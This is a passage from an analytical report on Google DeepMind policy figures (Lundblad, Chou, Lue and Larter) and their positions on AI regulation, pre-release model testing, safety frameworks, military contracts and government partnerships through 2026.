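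Lundblad could fairly answer that regulators can get evidence before anyone is harmed. Before anyone outside the company has access to a model, testers can measure whether it gives useful help with a weapon, and a regulator can act on the result. The evidence-based approach would then work, but only if someone has the authority to demand the tests and stop a release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis had since called for something similar, an American body that can screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grow. Screening fits easily with what Lundblad told Fry, but an industry-wide slowdown is much closer to the kind of ban he wanted to avoid.

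### Lundblad after DeepMind

Lundblad left DeepMind at some point after the conversation with Fry. He is a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, and writes a newsletter, *Unpredictable Patterns*. In the summer of 2025, when he may still have been at the company, his subjects moved from AI models to what people build with them. One essay in the newsletter was on regulating "orchestration", the way a system combines models and tools, and its subtitle proposes "abandoning the ontology of 'models'". Another explored whether AI agents form stable and consistent concepts, as a possible key to regulating them. A third covered possible rules on who pays when AI does damage, including an AI version of Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

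Lundblad and David Skelton published *The Future Habit*, a book about planning, with Biteback in February 2026. They teach readers to make predictions, write scenarios and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They recommend using AI for some of this. In *IP39*, a newsletter post about the book, Skelton (2026) applied the method to their own profession. He wrote that the era of "public policy as relationship management" is over because a new rule can now spread between countries within weeks. He urged policy teams to prepare for several possible futures instead of reacting to each crisis. The post is Skelton's, but the method suits Lundblad's belief that regulators cannot foresee how people will use a technology.

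Nothing in this later work clearly reverses what he said at DeepMind. His interest in orchestration extends the socio-technical view, since it treats a model as one part of a larger system. A bigger change came between 2000, when he doubted that rules could keep up with technology at all, and 2024, by which time he was discussing how to regulate AI well on behalf of a company that called regulation essential. His earlier writing shows that he was sceptical of heavy regulation years before a technology company paid him. This counts against the suspicion that he was simply putting his employer's case, though the suspicion is reasonable because any AI company would prefer harm reduction to bans.

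### Dorothy Chou and public engagement

Before joining DeepMind, Dorothy Chou spent seven years in communications and public policy at Google, ran corporate communications at Dropbox and developed Uber's policies on consumer protection, safety and self-driving cars, according to The AI Summit London's *Dorothy Chou*. At Google she created the industry's first transparency report.

Google launched the report in 2010. It shows, by country, how often governments ask the company to hand over users' data or remove material, and how often it complies. Twitter followed in 2012. Microsoft, Facebook and Apple joined in 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's disclosures, when technology companies badly wanted to show how little they gave to the authorities. The AI Summit London's biography puts the number of companies with such reports at more than 70. *Dorothy Chou*, which the London health partnership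 UCLPartners apparently published later, puts it at nearly 90.

Many companies adopted the format, but that does not show whether governments became more restrained. American secrecy rules also prevented companies from giving exact figures for national security requests. The report mostly reveals what governments want from Google, which is easier for Google to publish than an account of its own choices. To be equally open about itself, an AI laboratory would have to disclose things like the tests a model failed before launch.

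Chou led DeepMind's Public Engagement Lab. SXSW London's *Dorothy Chou* describes her work there as imagining possible futures with AI. UCLPartners adds that she ran strategy and partnerships in health, science and public institutions, and had a key role in the AI for Science Fund. Her colleague Ankur Vora led the public launch of the AlphaFold database of protein structures and tried out new formats for explaining science, according to CERN's *Vora, Ankur*.

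A launch like AlphaFold's is useful to scientists, but the company is telling people about something it has already decided to build. Public engagement can change a decision only if it starts before the decision is made. It is also more convincing if someone outside the company picks the participants, and if the company publishes their recommendations and explains why it did or did not follow them. It is unclear whether any of the Lab's projects met these conditions or led DeepMind to change a plan.

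Chou has since become a strategic adviser at Google DeepMind, and UCLPartners says she advises senior leaders on research ethics and responsible innovation. This could give her more influence over decisions than running public events did, because she can raise an objection before a project starts. But advice to executives is private, so the public cannot tell whether they follow it.

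## Tom Lue and Owen Larter on frontier AI and governments

Tom Lue, who oversees DeepMind's public policy, came to the subject as a government lawyer. He worked in all three branches of the US government for nearly a decade and, according to Stanford University, clerked for Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor. After working for Google and Waymo, he moved to DeepMind. He was its general counsel and head of governance in December 2023, when POLITICO interviewed him for *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Tom Lue* (Robertson, 2023). By September 2025 he was vice president for frontier AI global affairs, the title given in *Leadership in the Law* (2025), the law firm Mayer Brown's video conversation with him. He spoke there about having a sense of mission, being "both bold and responsible", and how AI gives more people access to legal information, themes too general to count as policy positions.

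Lue oversees legal work, public policy and frontier safety. If a government asked to test an unreleased Gemini model with its safeguards switched off, lawyers would have to judge the company's liability, policy staff would have to agree terms with the agency, and safety staff would have to work out whether the test would be informative. Lue can settle disagreements among these groups without having to compromise with other bosses, or at least take a single recommendation to his superiors. It is unclear whether he can also stop a launch or veto a contract, or how much of this remit he kept after the reorganisation of September 2026.

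### Lue's proposals and what became of them

Lue told Robertson that governments needed more AI expertise, because he had seen officials struggle to keep up with industry. He welcomed President Biden's executive order, which sped up the hiring of AI specialists, and the new AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both institutes survived but dropped "safety" from their names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one became the AI Security Institute.

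In the same interview, Lue complained that polarised argument about existential risk can overshadow AI's more immediate risks, though he thought developers and regulators should consider both. Five months later, in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, Lue (2024) wrote almost entirely about severe future risks, partly because he was setting out the company's hopes for a government summit on frontier safety.

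He wanted the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, then an interim document, to become permanent if it succeeded. He loosely modelled the idea on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. This has partly happened. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors published full editions in 2025 and 2026, and the UN has set up a separate scientific panel on AI. But governments do not approve the AI report line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. That approval makes the climate findings hard for governments to disown later.

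Lue also hoped the summits would become a regular forum with "a unique focus on frontier safety", so that they would not duplicate other meetings. The summits have continued, but their focus has widened. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. In July, the UN opened its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026), which created some of the overlap Lue wanted to avoid. His colleague Owen Larter seems happier with the change. In an interview during the Indian summit, reproduced in Infinity Compliance's *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*, he called it "great that this summit series is broadened out slightly". The company may have changed its mind since 2024, or Larter may have been polite because it was announcing a partnership with the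 host that week.

Lue's most practical proposal was about evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. He feared a "patchwork" of national tests that duplicate or contradict one another. The American and British institutes had already agreed to build a common approach, and he wanted the Seoul summit to start extending it to other countries by agreeing on a roadmap for standard benchmarks.

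Two years later, Google DeepMind's main new testing agreement was with one government, the United States. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps testers judge the danger if somebody gets round the safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still contain detailed information about it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the centre and renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Agreements that change with the administration are a weak basis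 for the common global approach Lue had in mind.

Lue had more success with frameworks for managing risk. DeepMind had just published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the framework, the company identifies capabilities that could cause severe harm, tests its models for them and plans how to respond if they appear. Lue offered it as a contribution to shared standards. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Google, promised to publish similar frameworks, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to do so. Each company still sets its own thresholds, so two companies could test similar models and reach different decisions about release.

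Google has since proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", a stronger measure than anything in Lue's post. Lawfare discussed the proposal with Kent Walker, the president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet. The industry would fund the organisation, technical experts would staff it and the federal government would oversee it. Hassabis has proposed a similar American standards body. According to the blog post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he wants it inside the government, on the model of FINRA, although FINRA is a private body that supervises stockbrokers under federal oversight. An American regulator could bind many of the leading developers, which no summit has managed to do. But other countries would then have to accept American tests or run their own, and running their own would create the patchwork Lue warned about.

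### A balancing test for military work

Lue also works with governments on national security. According to TechSpot, he said at a staff meeting in January 2026 that the company was "leaning more" into such work. Claw Times, a more obscure site, attributes the same words to Hassabis. Both sites were relaying a Business Insider report, and in both versions Lue and Hassabis defended the policy. Lue said the company had a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against Google's AI Principles, and that the main consideration was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks".

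Until February 2025 those principles ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Anyone who could read a contract could check it against a ban, but the result of a balancing test depends on who estimates the benefits and risks and how much they know about the uses. Lundblad also preferred weighing harms to bans, but he was mostly concerned with technology that regulators and courts could observe in use, while a military customer can keep its uses secret.

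The agreement Google signed with the Pentagon a few months later made the estimate even harder. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that under its terms Google "can't veto usage", according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, Google had to judge when it signed whether the benefits of every later use would exceed the risks. The company had reasons to agree. Hassabis argued that it made sense to help democratically elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others accepted similar terms, and when Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

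Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, writes that he drafted a 25-page alternative proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and that experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He says he sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but that nothing came of it before Google signed the deal. This is only Turner's account, and he resigned over the deal. It is unclear whether Lue saw the proposal. But the process Lue had described in January was an obvious place to consider such a proposal, and Google has not publicly explained why it rejected this one, if it did.

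### Larter at Microsoft and at DeepMind

Before joining Google DeepMind, Owen Larter spent 11 years at Microsoft in Britain and the United States, where he developed the frontier AI policy team in its Office of Responsible AI, according to the Ditchley Foundation. In 2023 he was the company's director of responsible AI public policy. In a slide presentation from that year, *Emerging trends and considerations on how to govern AI*, he offered Microsoft's internal rules as experience that others could learn from. Microsoft had an extra review for "sensitive uses", those that could have serious consequences for someone, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. The presentation ended with *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, a May 2023 Microsoft policy paper that called for a government agency to license the most capable models.

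At DeepMind, Larter starts from what a model can do. In the Indian interview, he described the Frontier Safety Framework as a way to monitor whether new systems develop dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or become harder for people to control. A review of uses would miss some of these dangers, because the developer may never learn that a user is building a weapon. But a test for dangerous capabilities would miss a harmless-looking program that ranks job applicants unfairly. Larter seems aware of this, as he warned against "segmenting" risks and said that companies should take the same approach to child safety as to cyberattacks, by understanding the technology, studying its effects in the real world, and testing the safeguards.

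He also asked for standard ways of testing systems and applying safeguards before release. This demands less than Microsoft's 2023 proposal, since a company can follow a testing standard without needing an official's permission to launch. He was speaking for a company in both jobs, so the difference may reflect his new employer's position more than a change in his own views.

Larter uses the usual definition of frontier systems, which covers different models as the technology improves. This suits a company, which can revise its framework each time, but is awkward for a legislature. California's law sets a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, and a model that exceeds it today may be ordinary in a few years. Larter told his interviewer that legal definitions are important but that it is easy to get caught up in semantics.

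Standards are one way to keep such details out of the law. In March 2026 Larter discussed standards and their relationship to the EU's AI Act on The AI Policy Podcast. The Act imposes broad duties, such as managing risk, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. So the people who write the standard decide much of what the law requires in practice, and many of them work for the companies that have to comply. Larter also wants common standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to The American Bazaar, he compared these standards to the open standards that helped the early internet grow.

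### How a national partnership works

Larter's team runs Google DeepMind's partnerships with governments, in which the company gives a country's public bodies access to its models, funding or expertise. The first partnerships were with Britain and the United States. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) announced the Indian partnership on 18 February 2026, during the summit.

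Such a partnership starts from a government's priorities, for example in science or education, and the company then needs a public body to work with. In India it chose the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government agency that funds research. Google Research and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also joined. The announcement does not include any signatories, the partnership's length or the terms for ending it, so the partnership could be based on anything from a contract to a statement of intent.

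The company gives Indian scientists access to AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of DNA mutations, and AI Co-scientist, a system of AI agents meant to act as a research collaborator. Google also supports training, mentoring and hackathons.

Separate projects with schools and universities make up much of the rest:

- Atal Tinkering Labs, a network of school workshops that serves 11 million students, will get help with teaching robotics and coding and an AI assistant based on the national curriculum.
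- PM Publishers, a private company, will print codes in two million textbooks that pupils can scan to reach a version of Gemini set up for that book.
- The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay received $2 million from Google.org towards a centre for Indian language technology. It also received $50,000 to process health policy documents in Indian languages with Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download.

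Google announced a $30 million fund for AI in science at the same time, but applicants from any country can compete for it, so the money is not reserved for India.

India contributes its schools, its researchers' time and its knowledge of dozens of languages that AI models handle less well than English. Google gains new users and better products. Larter called India "one of our most important markets" and said that good performance in local languages makes commercial sense as well as being right. Indian students already use Gemini daily more than students anywhere else. The holder of a similar job in Washington, advertised in Google DeepMind's *US Frontier Policy Lead* (2026), is expected to turn government requirements into projects and "potential commercial opportunities", and also lobbies on federal and state AI policy.

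Larter's team leads the partnerships and also tries to shape regulation around the world, which is a reason to worry about influence. Officials who rely on Google DeepMind for tools and training may be slower to regulate it, even if nobody asks them for a favour. They may also come to see the technology mainly as the company explains it.

Larter argues that governments cannot regulate something they don't understand, and that companies have a responsibility to tell them what AI can do now and where it is heading. He also thinks governments should use AI themselves. This is a good point, because an official who has used a model knows about failures that a briefing would leave out. But a government can get that experience from several suppliers, and it can hire independent experts to check what each of them tells it.

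Some projects make a country more dependent on Google than others. The researchers in Bombay could keep using their copy of Gemma if the partnership ended. The codes in the textbooks would stop working if Google withdrew the service, and a school that had planned its lessons around them would have to start again. So the concern about dependence seems strongest for schools, where the evidence of benefit is also limited. Hassabis and colleagues cite an early analysis of a randomised trial in which students tried to deepen their understanding in almost three-quarters of their conversations with Gemini. That figure measures what the students wanted from the conversations, not how much they learned.

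### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

Larter sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that develops good practice for testing models and reducing their risks. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it in 2023, while Larter was still at Microsoft, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In his Seoul post, Lue wrote that the companies use the forum to talk to the American and British safety institutes about how to evaluate frontier models. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in their systems.

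Competing laboratories have good reason to cooperate, because a trick that makes one laboratory's model give instructions for a weapon may also work on the others' models. A private warning lets them fix the problem before the trick spreads. The Forum can also agree on a testing method faster than a standards body can. But its members pay for it and sit on its board, and it cannot stop any of them from releasing a model. They may also accept only methods that none of them finds too demanding. In June 2026, Frazier and Larter discussed the Forum's role and the shortage of people trained in AI policy, a problem Lue had raised in 2023.

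The US government has since sought its own commitments from the companies. On 29 September 2026, Sundar Pichai signed a White House accord that commits Google to internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Six companies signed the accord, which is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

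Neither Lue nor Larter is known to have commented publicly on the accord. Both have a stake in how Google carries it out, because the quality of an audit depends on the auditor's access to models and records, and the laboratory's policy staff help decide what access Google will offer.
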